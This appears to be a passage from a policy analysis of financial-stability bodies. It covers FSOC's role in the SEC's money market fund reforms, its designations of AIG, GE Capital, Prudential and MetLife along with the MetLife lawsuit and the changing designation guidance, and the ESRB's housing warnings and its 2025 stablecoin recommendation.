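None of this bound the SEC yet. Only a final recommendation, after public comment, would start the 90 days in which the SEC had to comply or explain why it would not. The council promised not to issue one if the SEC first made meaningful reforms. FSOC also pointed out that, if the SEC refused, the council could designate funds or their managers for Federal Reserve supervision, or treat some of the industry's activities as payment systems that needed stricter standards. The SEC therefore risked losing some of its control over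 the industry to another agency.

The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, complained that FSOC was sending back the ideas the SEC's commissioners had just declined to publish, and that only the SEC had the expertise to judge them. It later disputed whether section 120 allowed FSOC to make the recommendations.

### What the SEC adopted

The economists delivered their study on 30 November. Within days Aguilar said the study had allayed his concerns and showed that "the 2010 amendments weren't enough", according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Aguilar Open to Changes in Money Fund Regs* (2012). In June 2013 the SEC voted unanimously to publish a proposal.

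The SEC adopted the final rule on 23 July 2014 by three votes to two. According to Crane Data, the new chair, Mary Jo White, voted in favour with Aguilar and Gallagher, while Kara Stein and Michael Piwowar voted against. Aguilar and Gallagher, who gave White her majority, were two of the three commissioners who had stopped Schapiro's plan.

The rule required institutional prime and municipal funds, which serve companies and other organisations, to sell and buy back shares at market value, rounded to four decimal places. In the SEC's example, investors who left would get 99.6 cents and those who stayed would be no worse off. Funds for individuals and funds that hold government debt kept the $1 price.

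The SEC also gave prime and municipal funds two ways to slow a run. If the assets a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total, its board could charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals or suspend them for up to ten business days (a "gate"). If they fell below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided otherwise.

Piwowar dissented mainly because he thought a floating price would not stop runs, and Stein mainly because she objected to the fees and gates, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *SEC Amends Money Market Fund Regulations*. Funds had two years to comply, so the main changes took effect in 2016, seven years after the Treasury's June 2009 plan asked for a review of the funds' structure.

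### Pressure or evidence?

In *Statement from Secretary Lew on the Final Money Market Mutual Fund Rule*, Jack Lew, by then Treasury Secretary, credited FSOC with identifying the risk and encouraging the responsible regulator to act. Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, also stressed the council's role. Aguilar gave a different account. Crane Data quotes him as saying that the commissioners "began productive discussions" after they received the study. The SEC's 2014 announcement of the rule cites its own staff's analysis and does not mention FSOC.

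The people giving these accounts had reasons to favor them. Lew chaired the council he was praising, and a commissioner who had blocked a plan and then voted for a similar one would rather credit evidence than pressure. The timing doesn't settle whether FSOC's pressure changed the commissioners' position. They asked for the study before Geithner wrote his letter, which suggests that they might have acted without that pressure. But they asked three weeks after Schapiro had publicly blamed them, and FSOC voted 17 days before the study arrived.

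The best evidence for FSOC's influence is its response to Aguilar's main objection, that cash would move into unregulated funds, and the SEC's use of its work. FSOC asked for comment on that danger and promised to deal with similar products consistently. According to Crane Data, Aguilar publicly welcomed the attention Geithner and the council gave the issue. The SEC's 2013 proposal also analysed FSOC's options at length and drew on public letters to the council. FSOC probably led the SEC to decide sooner and made it harder for the commissioners to do no more than study the issue.

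FSOC had less influence on the content of the SEC's rules. The SEC adopted the floating price for only some funds, and it did not adopt either capital buffer or the hold-back. Instead it chose fees and gates, which FSOC had questioned in 2012 because they might make runs across the industry more likely. A week after the SEC's vote, the council decided not to issue a final recommendation, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting July 31, 2014* (2014). It said it would monitor the effects of the rules, particularly the fees and gates.

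### The gate and the 2023 rule

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of assets, from publicly offered institutional prime funds in two weeks, and the Federal Reserve again had to step in.

These funds had floating prices, so rounding can't have been the reason. The gate appears to have been part of the reason. Suppose a fund can turn 35% of its assets into cash within a week and uses these to pay departing investors. Once just over 7% of the money has left, the share drops below 30% and the board may close the gate. Funds had to publish the figure daily, so investors could watch it fall, and those who needed their cash had good reason to leave before it reached 30%. Managers tried to stay above the line by selling longer-term debt in a market with few buyers instead of using the cash they held for redemptions. No fund charged a fee or closed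 its gate, according to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), so any effect on investors came from the possibility alone.

Several fund companies told the SEC that the whole short-term debt market had seized up and that money market funds were not a significant cause. They have a fair point about the market, but it doesn't explain why investors rushed to withdraw before a fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30%.

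The SEC adopted a new design in July 2023, again by three votes to two (Carroll, Cohen and Roberson 2023, *The SEC's Money Market Fund Reforms*). It abolished the gates and stopped tying fees to the 30% line. Institutional prime and municipal funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals in a day exceed 5% of their assets, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial. If investors withdraw $600 million from a $10 billion fund and raising the cash costs 0.5%, they pay the $3 million themselves. The SEC had first proposed adjusting the share price for the same purpose, but dropped the idea after fund companies objected that it would be hard to operate.

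| | FSOC's options, 2012 | SEC rule, 2014 | SEC rule, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating price | All funds | Institutional prime and municipal funds | No change |
| Capital buffer | Up to 1%, or 3% | None | None |
| Cost of leaving | 3% held back for 30 days | Possible fee or gate when liquid assets run low | Fee on days of heavy withdrawals; no gates |
| Assets available within a week | 30%, possibly more | 30% | 50% |

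Prime funds held almost 60% of all money market fund assets in 2012 but less than 20% in March 2023, when government funds held $4.4 trillion of the $5.7 trillion total. The 2014 rule probably caused much of the shift to government funds, because institutions that wanted a fixed $1 share price could get it only from them.

### What a threat can do

FSOC never made its 2012 section 120 proposal final, so the SEC never had to adopt the recommendation or explain in writing why it had not. FSOC appears to have made no other section 120 proposal in the following decade. After the 2020 run on money market funds, it returned to persuasion, issuing a public statement on reform in June 2021. The SEC published its reform proposal that December.

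One reason for such restraint is that the head of the agency receiving the recommendation sits on FSOC. In 2012 Schapiro, the SEC chair, wanted the recommendation and had failed to persuade her fellow commissioners, so FSOC could act unanimously. Had she opposed it, the other members would have had to outvote a colleague whose help they might need later and who could help outvote them in turn. Even an agency head who supports a recommendation may be unable to get it adopted. Schapiro had one vote of ten on FSOC and one of five at the SEC, and FSOC could not bind the other four commissioners. By contrast, the Bank of England's staff hold six of the FPC's twelve votes, and the PRA is part of the Bank.

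Section 120 works best when a regulator is divided or hesitant. It makes a refusal public and gives a wavering commissioner a reason to reopen the question. It is weaker for improving a rule that a regulator has already chosen. In July 2014 FSOC could have recommended that the SEC drop the gates, and the SEC would have had to reply within 90 days. But White had just won the vote by a margin of one, with Gallagher and Aguilar on her side, and reopening the package might have lost her the floating price as well.

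## FSOC's designation of AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife

When FSOC warned the fund industry in 2012 that it might designate funds or their managers, it had not yet designated any company. Over the next two years it designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's lending arm, GE Capital, which placed them under Federal Reserve supervision. All four designations had ended by October 2018. FSOC has designated no company since MetLife, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

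### Finding a threat

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act allows FSOC to designate a company if its "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability, or if its size, connections or mix of activities could do so even when the company is sound. FSOC relied on the distress ground all four times. It assumed the company was already in serious trouble and assessed who else would be harmed. The law does not specify whether FSOC must also consider how likely that distress is, and much of the later dispute was about this question.

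Under its April 2012 guidance, FSOC assessed companies in three stages. It began with those that had at least $50 billion of assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied public information and regulators' records, and finally asked the remaining companies for their own data. To judge how much damage a company's distress might do, FSOC looked at its size, its links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing its services. It treated heavy borrowing, reliance on short-term funding and weak existing regulation as signs that a company was vulnerable.

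A designated insurer kept its state regulators, but the Federal Reserve also supervised the whole group. The insurer had to file a plan for its own orderly failure and could expect new standards on capital, liquidity and risk management. The Federal Reserve did not set such standards for GE Capital until July 2015, two years after FSOC voted to designate it. Bank rules suit insurers badly, so Congress amended the law in December 2014 to let the Federal Reserve write different capital rules for them. The Federal Reserve published proposals in June 2016 but had finished none of them when the last insurer lost its designation, so the insurers had a few years of Federal Reserve supervision without ever facing a new capital requirement.

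### Seven votes out of ten

Insurance Journal (2013) reported that in April 2013 three companies were in the final stage of review and business groups were already warning that FSOC could face lawsuits. AIG and GE Capital, the first two companies designated, did not ask for a hearing.

| Company | Assets when designated | Designated | Label ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | About $550bn | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
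| GE Capital | About $540bn | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential | About $710bn | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | About $900bn | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital relied heavily on short-term borrowing and was one of the largest American issuers of commercial paper. Money market funds bought much of that paper, so trouble at GE Capital could have started a run on the funds like the one in 2008. FSOC also expected a distressed GE Capital to cut its lending to mid-sized businesses, which might have struggled to borrow elsewhere.

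The case for designating the insurers was less obvious. A life insurer collects premiums for decades before it pays most claims, so it faces a much lower risk of a run than a bank does. But customers can cash in many life policies and annuities early. FSOC argued that if enough of them did so at a failing insurer, it would have to sell its bonds quickly at low prices. FSOC also argued that banks and other firms that had lent to the insurer or traded derivatives with it would lose money.

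After a hearing that Prudential had requested, FSOC designated the company by seven votes to two, with the chair of the SEC not voting. Designation required at least seven votes. Edward DeMarco, who ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and Roy Woodall, the council's insurance expert, voted against. Woodall objected that the industry's experience gave no basis for expecting customers to cash in policies on the scale FSOC envisaged. He also argued that FSOC had taken too little account of state regulators' powers over failing insurers, which include freezing withdrawals. FSOC replied that a freeze at one big insurer might frighten the customers of others. Woodall also cast the only vote against designating MetLife, which the council approved by nine votes to one.

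The fire-sale argument is weaker for a single insurer than for a group of banks. Suppose customers cash in $25 billion of policies within weeks and the insurer sells corporate bonds to pay them. At the price impact that Duarte and Eisenbach cite for such bonds, 0.075% per $10 billion, prices fall by less than 0.2%. FSOC's conclusion therefore depends on the market already being under stress, or on customers running from several insurers at once. Both are possible in a crisis, which FSOC's guidance told it to assume, but a critic could reasonably ask how much of the damage the insurer itself would cause.

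### MetLife goes to court

MetLife sued FSOC in January 2015. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled in MetLife's favour on 30 March 2016.

MetLife argued that FSOC had never assessed how likely the company was to get into distress. FSOC answered that Congress had told it to decide whether distress "could" threaten stability, which meant assuming the distress. Judge Collyer based her ruling on FSOC's 2012 guidance and did not decide what the statute required. The guidance listed six factors, three of them as evidence of a company's vulnerability, but in MetLife's case FSOC had used all six to judge the effects of distress and none to judge its likelihood. An agency may change its approach if it admits the change and gives a reason, but FSOC had insisted that its approach had not changed.

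Collyer also found that FSOC had assumed that other firms would be damaged, without estimating their losses or identifying which of them would be in danger. It had added up exposures without properly allowing for collateral and other protection. If a bank has lent an insurer $1 billion against $700 million of collateral, and the insurer's creditors eventually recover half of the unsecured part, the bank loses $150 million, far less than its $1 billion exposure. FSOC argued that nobody can forecast a financial crisis in such detail and that the law called for expert judgement. This is true up to a point, but the council had spent 17 months on the company and could fairly have been asked for a rough range of losses.

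The last issue was whether FSOC had to consider the cost of regulation. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2015, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that an agency deciding whether regulation was "appropriate" had to consider its cost. Section 113 requires FSOC to consider ten listed matters and any other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. Collyer reasoned that cost was such a factor, because very expensive regulation could itself weaken a company, and that FSOC had refused to consider it. FSOC replied that Congress had listed the matters to consider and left out cost. FSOC also could not have calculated the cost with any confidence, because the Federal Reserve had yet to write the standards.

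The government appealed, and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, supported it in a brief. Critics of the ruling objected mainly to the idea that regulators should predict which firms will fail. AIG's history supports their objection, since the main rating agencies kept the company in the double-A range, near the top of their scales, until the day before its rescue. But FSOC could have addressed Collyer's point about the likelihood of failure by rewriting its guidance, while her ruling on cost was harder to overcome because it rested on the statute.

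The appeal court heard the case in October 2016 but had not decided it when the Trump administration took office. In January 2018 FSOC and MetLife agreed to drop the appeal, so no higher court has ruled on Collyer's reasoning. Her opinion does not bind other judges, but any company that FSOC designates can sue in the same court and would probably cite it.

### How the labels came off

General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital. By June 2016 the business had shrunk by more than half, relied much less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned an American bank, and FSOC removed its designation. Supporters of designation consider this its one clear success, because the company became less dangerous in order to escape it. Shareholders also had reasons to want a smaller GE Capital, which had nearly brought down its parent in 2008, so the costs of supervision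 probably sped up a sale that General Electric might have made anyway. In 2018 GE Capital disclosed that it needed to set aside $15 billion over seven years for old insurance policies. The news hurt General Electric's shareholders but caused no wider trouble, which is at least consistent with designation having made GE Capital less dangerous.

AIG stayed in one piece, though the investor Carl Icahn publicly urged it to split up and shed its designation. FSOC released it in September 2017, citing cuts to its debts and its dealings in derivatives. Six of the nine members who voted were in favour. Prudential changed least. Its assets had grown from about $710 billion to more than $800 billion when FSOC released it a year later, in effect changing its mind about the same facts. Jeremy Kress, a law professor, argued that the decision was unlawful because the company had become no safer.

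In January 2016, before it won in court, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American retail business, citing the burden of regulation, and it went ahead after the ruling. The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring have argued that the threat of designation disciplines large companies even when FSOC doesn't designate them. The GE Capital and MetLife cases give that argument some support, but the threat works only while companies believe FSOC might carry it out.

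### Four versions of the guidance

The versions of FSOC's guidance differ mainly on five points:

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | Proposed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where FSOC starts | Individual companies | Activities across the market | Wherever the risk is | Activities across the market |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes, including effects on growth |
| Likelihood of distress | Disputed in the MetLife case | Yes | No | Yes |
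| What counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial harm to finance's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
| Fixed period to repair the problem first | None | None | None | 180 days |

In its 2019 guidance, the council said it expected to consider designation only in rare instances, for example when no regulator had authority over a dangerous activity. In 2023 it stopped treating designation as a last resort so that it could respond to a threat whatever its source. It also stopped assessing a company's likelihood of distress, which dealt with Collyer's objection that it had not followed its own guidance.

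The Council approved the 2019 guidance on designating non-banks unanimously, according to RegReport's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). All ten voting members supported its replacement (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023), and the proposal of 25 March 2026 to return to the 2019 approach also passed unanimously. Jerome Powell led the Federal Reserve at all three votes, while most of the other members changed with the President. At the 2026 vote, Powell said it was right to set the bar for designation "very high", according to the minutes (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026).

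Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would usually raise a risky activity privately with the regulators responsible for it. It could send an agency a written notice and request a written answer by a set date. This process resembles section 120 without the public recommendation. The proposal would also make section 120 harder to use, because FSOC would have to check that the agency would do a cost-benefit analysis of the new standards, or do one itself.

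If that failed and FSOC turned to a company, the company would have the 180 days to fix problems after a preliminary review and before the full one. The Federal Register (2026) text would not change the council's separate emergency power to act faster.

Under the proposal, FSOC would also weigh a designation's effects on growth as a cost when deciding on each company. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) suggests that this would give companies under review more room to argue against designation. The council would also drop "destabilizing activities" from its list of vulnerabilities because it considers the 2023 council's definition circular.

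### Activities or companies

Supporters of an activities-first approach think designation treats competitors unequally. If three similar insurers sell the same risky product and FSOC designates only one, that insurer bears extra costs and the other two can take its customers. A rule on the product would cover all three. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told the March meeting that designation meant "picking winners and losers" and doubted that standards for large banks would suit such varied businesses. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA and Trades Support Proposed Interpretive Guidance*, a comment that several trade bodies signed, argues that FSOC should look at activities first because truly systemic risks tend to cross companies and industries.

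Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, had been on the team that helped MetLife fight its designation. He described the government's conduct as among the worst abuses of power he had seen in his career, and said that a cost-benefit analysis was legally necessary. Paul Atkins of the SEC voted for the proposal but thought it could not fix a power that Congress should never have created.

Consumer and environmental groups opposed it. In *Comment to FSOC* (2026), Public Citizen, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club point out that FSOC cannot regulate activities and can only advise agencies, which may decline. They regard a cost-benefit test as contrary to the statute and object that the costs to a company are far easier to count than the benefit of preventing a crisis. On the likelihood of distress, they note that the investment bank Bear Stearns and Silicon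 Valley Bank both looked healthy shortly before they collapsed, in 2008 and 2023 respectively.

Whether designation is worthwhile depends heavily on that likelihood, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an insurer's failure would cost the economy $300 billion, and Federal Reserve supervision would cut the chance of it by a third, at a cost of $100 million a year. If the chance of failure is one in 500 a year, supervision is worth $200 million a year and FSOC should designate the company. If the chance is one in 2,000, supervision is worth $50 million a year and FSOC should not. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a firm that has never failed. FSOC says it would assess the likelihood for a period of general stress, using judgement where it lacked numbers, and would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. This makes the test considerably easier to meet, but a company's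 lawyers could still challenge the estimate.

The activities approach works best where a regulator has authority over the activity. It would have done little about AIG before 2008, because in 2000 Congress had exempted from regulation most of the credit derivatives that ruined the company. Had FSOC existed then, it could have asked Congress for a law or turned to designation. Under the proposal, FSOC would have to establish that other routes had failed before designating a company, and it concedes that starting with activities and analysing costs "may delay efforts" to deal with a threat that designation would handle better.

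William Pulte, who runs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and Public Citizen both singled out nonbank mortgage companies as important to the whole financial system. Pulte supported the proposal because he sees supervision as the bigger danger to these companies, and disrupting them could be disastrous for housing finance. Public Citizen is more concerned about the companies falling into distress and wants FSOC to consider designating some of them, since nonbanks now make about two-thirds of American mortgages.

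The public comment period closed on 14 May 2026. Asset managers and insurers welcomed the proposal, which would make it "all but impossible" for the Federal Reserve to supervise them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026). Treasury staff presented the comments to the council on 15 July, when it was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions votes on the budget and the minutes at the 29 September meeting but none on the guidance, so the 2023 version was still in force then.

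### Rules for a power nobody has to use

The guidance matters less than its repeated revision suggests. FSOC says the 2026 proposal is not binding, apart from its procedural parts. Under any version, the council may decline to designate a company that meets the test, and the Treasury Secretary can block any designation by voting no, without revising the guidance.

In July 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other trade associations complained to the Treasury Secretary that every administration since 2010 had significantly altered the designation rules, and asked for a return to the 2019 version. Lise Kruse, a state bank regulator and non-voting FSOC member, told the council's March meeting that the process should be durable and broadly accepted. A 2019 FSOC rule slows changes a little by requiring the council to seek public comment before amending its guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell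 (2026) note that in 2023 the council kept its method for analysing risks in a separate document, outside that rule. The 2026 proposal would bring the method back under the rule, so a later council would need another round of comments to change it.

Rewriting the guidance also leaves an administration less time to act on it. The Biden administration's council finished its version in November 2023, which left about 14 months to designate a company before the next President took office. MetLife's final review and hearing had taken 17 months.

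## ESRB warnings and recommendations, from housing to stablecoins

The ESRB can only warn and recommend. By December 2024 it had issued four rounds of warnings and 30 recommendations, according to its review of that year. Three of the four rounds were about housing, so housing gives the longest record of whether countries act on the ESRB's warnings and recommendations. A 2025 recommendation on stablecoins, a kind of crypto token, is a harder test because it asked the European Commission to act, and the Commission had already taken the opposite view.

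### Eighteen warnings about housing

In September 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries that weaknesses in their housing markets could threaten financial stability over the medium term. It warned five more in June 2019 and another five in December 2021. All 18 then tightened their rules. When the ESRB reviewed the results, it judged eight responses sufficient and ten insufficient, and eight of the ten countries went on to receive recommendations:

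| Warned in | Response sufficient | Insufficient, recommendation followed | Insufficient, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | United Kingdom | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | |
| June 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Iceland, Norway | Germany | |
| December 2021 | Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | | Bulgaria, Croatia |

The ESRB planned to look at Bulgaria and Croatia again in early 2025. In July 2025 the deputy head of its secretariat still counted eight housing recommendations, according to the ESRB's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the year to March 2026.

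Of the countries the ESRB warned in 2016, only the UK satisfied it, where a limit on high loan-to-income mortgages had been in force for almost two years before the warning.

Most of the 18 either raised banks' capital requirements or limited what people could borrow. The ESRB counts both as tightening, but they have different effects. Norway, for example, has had a minimum risk weight for mortgages since the end of 2020 and raised it from 20% to 25% in July 2025. A bank with 100 billion kroner of mortgages at the minimum now counts them as 25 billion of risk-weighted assets instead of 20 billion. If its total capital requirement is 15%, it needs another 750 million kroner of capital. That helps absorb losses if borrowers default, but, as the FPC argued in 2014, it does little to limit how much families borrow.

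### Austria: into law and out again

Austria first responded to the ESRB's 2016 warning with voluntary guidelines on mortgage lending, which its financial stability committee published in 2018. The ESRB decided that these were not enough and recommended legally binding limits in December 2021. Austria introduced them in June 2022, capping mortgages at 90% of the property's value, payments at 40% of the borrower's income, and loan terms at 35 years.

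A couple with €4,000 a month after tax who want a €400,000 flat could borrow up to €360,000 under the first limit. At an interest rate of 3% over 35 years, they would pay €1,385 a month, which is below the €1,600 that the second limit allows. At 5% they would pay €1,817, so the most they could borrow would be €317,000, and they would need €83,000 of their own money instead of €40,000. The limit on the length of the loan stops them from borrowing €332,000 over 40 years instead.

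The second limit therefore restricts lending much more when interest rates are high, and the European Central Bank began raising rates in July 2022, a month after Austria adopted the limits. Austrian lenders faced only guidelines for most of the boom that had worried the ESRB. Five years and nine months passed between the warning and the binding rule. In Britain, a binding rule followed 11 months after the FPC's report of November 2013.

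In Austria, the ESRB's recommendation seems to have mattered more than its warning. The country went more than five years after the warning without a binding limit, then adopted one six months after the recommendation. This is probably the best evidence in the housing cases that the ESRB can change what a country does, though Austrian officials may also have been responding to rising house prices.

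In July 2025 Austria kept its three mortgage limits at the same levels but made them non-binding. It also introduced a 1% capital buffer that month for bank loans to construction and property companies, which protects banks against losses on those loans but does not address household debt. The ESRB's annual report records the change to the mortgage limits and contains no objection to it.

Loosening may have been the right decision. Germany cut its buffer on loans secured by housing from 2% to 1% in May 2025 because its market had stabilised. Belgium removed a 6% mortgage buffer in July 2026 and raised its general countercyclical buffer, which can cover the remaining mortgage risk. Both countries can ask for the extra capital again, with some notice. But Austria went back to the kind of arrangement that the ESRB had found too weak in 2021, and no one could make the case for another law until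 the next housing boom was well under way.

### How the grading works

A team of experts from the ESRB's member institutions, with help from its secretariat, reads the addressees' reports on what they have done, discusses the reports with them and proposes grades. The General Board approves the results and the ESRB publishes them. Addressees that acted can be graded fully, largely or partially compliant. An addressee that did nothing can still pass if the team finds its inaction "sufficiently explained".

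The process is slow. The ESRB expected to make its first assessment of a 2022 recommendation on commercial property in 2026, and it planned a third round of assessment that year for its 2014 guidance on countercyclical buffers.

In one recent case, the ESRB had asked the EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, to prepare a joint response to any cyberattack big enough to endanger the financial system. They delivered their report, and the team gave them a good grade, "largely compliant", while noting that the scheme was short of resources and that the authorities still had to develop it further. The grade seems fair for the work they had been asked to do, but it does not measure whether Europe could cope with such an attack.

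The 2024 review added up all the grades for the 24 recommendations assessed by then:

| Grade | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | 61% |
| Largely compliant | 16% |
| Partially compliant | 3% |
| No action, sufficiently explained | 20% |

The ESRB has found only one jurisdiction non-compliant, over a 2020 recommendation on margin calls, the demands for cash that firms face when their derivatives lose value. The four shares add up to 100% without that case, so it presumably rounds to zero, which would mean the tally covers more than 200 grades.

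### What the tally can show

The ESRB says these figures are evidence that its system works well. They are less impressive than they look, partly because the ESRB counts every grade for every addressee as one observation, and a recommendation may have one addressee or 90. Suppose it asks 90 authorities to share some data and 85 do so. It also asks one government to change its mortgage law in a way that would bind lenders, and the government refuses. The pooled compliance rate is 93%, but the average of the rates for the two recommendations is 47%.

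Explained inaction is harder to interpret. Sometimes doing nothing is plainly right. When Austria introduced its buffer on loans to property companies, the ESRB recommended that other countries apply it to their own banks' lending in Austria, and suggested exempting banks with less than €100 million of such loans. A country whose banks all lend less than that has nothing to do. In other cases an addressee may disagree with the ESRB and argue its case well. The tally counts both as explained inaction, which makes up 20% of the grades. Between 77% and 97% of the grades represent a satisfactory response, depending on how many of those explanations one accepts.

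The graders also come from the institutions that the ESRB grades, and their bosses approve the results. A central bank that grades another harshly this year may be graded by it next year. But the housing reviews are evidence against general leniency, since the board judged that ten of its members' 18 countries had done too little. People may find it easier to be strict about a whole country's policy than about a colleague's report.

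Those housing reviews also give a more useful figure than the compliance tally. They assessed whether a country's measures were enough for the risk, and 44% of the responses passed. The compliance tally mostly measures whether addressees did what the ESRB requested, and 77% did. One would expect weaker results from warnings because they carry no duty to act or explain, but addressees can also follow a request without removing the risk.

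These figures don't show what countries would have done without the ESRB. It warned the countries whose housing markets looked riskiest, and their own central banks had the same reason to worry. Countries also tighten without a country warning, as Cyprus, Greece, Poland and Spain did when they raised their countercyclical buffers in the year to March 2026. A better test would compare the warned countries with others whose housing markets looked nearly as risky.

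The ESRB replies that the tally understates its influence. It argues that national authorities act early to avoid a recommendation, and that these cases never appear in the statistics. The 2024 review adds that some authorities may even welcome a recommendation because it helps them overcome political opposition at home. Both claims are plausible, and the second fits what the IMF, FSB and BIS say about recommendations in general.

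The record only partly supports the first claim. Seven of the eight countries warned in 2016 did too little to avoid a recommendation, even though they knew from the warning that the ESRB was watching. Only three of the ten countries warned later did too little. Governments may have learned by then that the ESRB follows up, or the later countries may have had easier problems to fix.

The fourth round of warnings is even harder to judge. It was a general warning that the ESRB addressed to the whole EU in September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some of the dangers it described never materialised. The 2024 review says that the warning's effect is hard to measure, but that it helped officials push through reforms.

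### One coin, two issuers

A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar, by holding reserves such as bank deposits. The EU regulates these tokens under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Since mid-2024 some companies have issued a single token through two firms, one inside the EU and one outside. Each firm holds part of the reserves under its own country's law, but holders can treat all the tokens as identical. National supervisors had authorised two such issuers by September 2025. Companies using this arrangement include the world's second-largest stablecoin issuer.

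A run on a stablecoin that starts outside the EU could drain the reserves held in Europe. Suppose people outside the EU hold $95 billion of a token and people inside it hold $5 billion, and the American and European issuers hold matching reserves. Holders outside the EU become worried and want to redeem a fifth of their tokens, worth $19 billion. The American issuer charges a fee or is slow to pay, whereas MiCA forbids redemption fees. If a quarter of those tokens go to the European issuer, it has to pay out $4.75 billion, leaving $250 million for European holders with $5 billion of tokens.

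The two firms have an arrangement for this, under which the American issuer is supposed to send reserves to Europe. According to the ESRB's *Recommendation on third-country multi-issuer stablecoin schemes* (2025), such transfers are most likely to fail when the European issuer needs them, because authorities in a crisis may keep money at home to protect their own citizens. European supervisors would then be responsible for debts that arose outside their control.

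A run could also hurt European banks. MiCA requires issuers to keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits, and in some cases 60%. The European firm in the example might therefore have between $1.5 billion and $3 billion on deposit, and it would have to withdraw most of that in a run. The ESRB found that issuers place such deposits with only a few banks, some of them in small countries. Bank failures can also hurt stablecoins. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the price of USDC, a large dollar stablecoin, fell well below a dollar.

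MiCA does not address whether an EU firm may issue a stablecoin jointly with a firm outside the EU. Some national authorities take this to mean that joint issuance is allowed, and others that it is banned. Under EU rules a firm authorised in one member state can operate in all of them, so an issuer that one country turns away can get its licence in another and still sell to the first country's residents. A cautious national supervisor therefore cannot protect its own public alone, which is a good reason for an EU body to get involved.

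The General Board adopted its recommendation on 25 September 2025, and the ESRB (2025) published it on 20 October. The main request was that the Commission treat these schemes as not permitted under MiCA, and that it do so by the end of the year. The rest was a fallback in case the Commission declined:

| Addressee | Request | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Treat the schemes as not permitted | End of 2025 |
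| Commission | Propose a way to judge whether foreign rules match MiCA; make agreements with foreign supervisors; study what could block transfers of reserves; propose making joint issue a ground for EU-level supervision | End of 2026 |
| National supervisors or the European Banking Authority | Check that issuers' banks can move money across borders quickly; collect data on tokens, holders and reserves | End of 2026 |
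| European Securities and Markets Authority | Standardise what issuers disclose about the risks | End of 2026 |
| European Banking Authority | Update its guidance and stress tests for these issuers | End of 2027 |
| European Securities and Markets Authority | Align how countries supervise crypto service firms | End of 2027 |

### The Commission's answer

The ESRB had reason to include a fallback, because the Commission had already resisted the case against joint issue. The European Central Bank, whose president chairs the ESRB, had circulated a paper making that case in April 2025 without persuading the Commission. Cointelegraph's *Brussels' softer tone on foreign stablecoins sparks industry optimism* reports that in June a Commission spokesperson called a run "highly unlikely" and said foreign holders would mainly redeem in places like the United States, where most of the tokens and reserves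 are.

The second half of that answer does little to resolve the concern. In the example above, three-quarters of the foreign redemptions took place in America, and the European reserve was still nearly empty. The American side of the scheme is so much larger that a small share of its holders can drain the European reserve. The first half is a judgement about probability, and reasonable people can disagree about it. Issuers also have a strong commercial reason to move reserves in time, since a default in Europe would destroy confidence in the token everywhere.

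*Multi-issuance stablecoins and MiCA's first real credibility test* (2025), a study by the Brussels research institute ECRI, describes the Commission in a standoff with the central bank and leading members of the European Parliament. According to the study, the Commission was trying to resolve the matter through internal procedures and avoid the political debate its opponents wanted. The Commission's comments to the press in October 2025, after the recommendation, suggested that its view had not changed, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU third country stablecoin multi-issuance schemes under MiCAR*.

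The end-of-year deadline passed without the ruling the ESRB wanted. On 20 May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on MiCA as a whole. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the Commission acknowledged there for the first time that the law permits joint issue for all stablecoins. *MiCA review asks whether EU's crypto regime is fit for the future*, by the law firm Linklaters, also describes joint issue as permissible and notes that the Commission is asking whether it should remain so.

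So the Commission rejected the main request but took up much of the fallback. Of the 86 questions in the consultation's technical part, 14 deal with global stablecoins, as Freshfields' *MiCA under Review* (2026) explains. In these, the Commission asks respondents to rate the dangers the ESRB had described, including runs that drain European reserves and foreign limits on transfers. It also asks about the system the ESRB had requested for recognising foreign rules, and about several safeguards.

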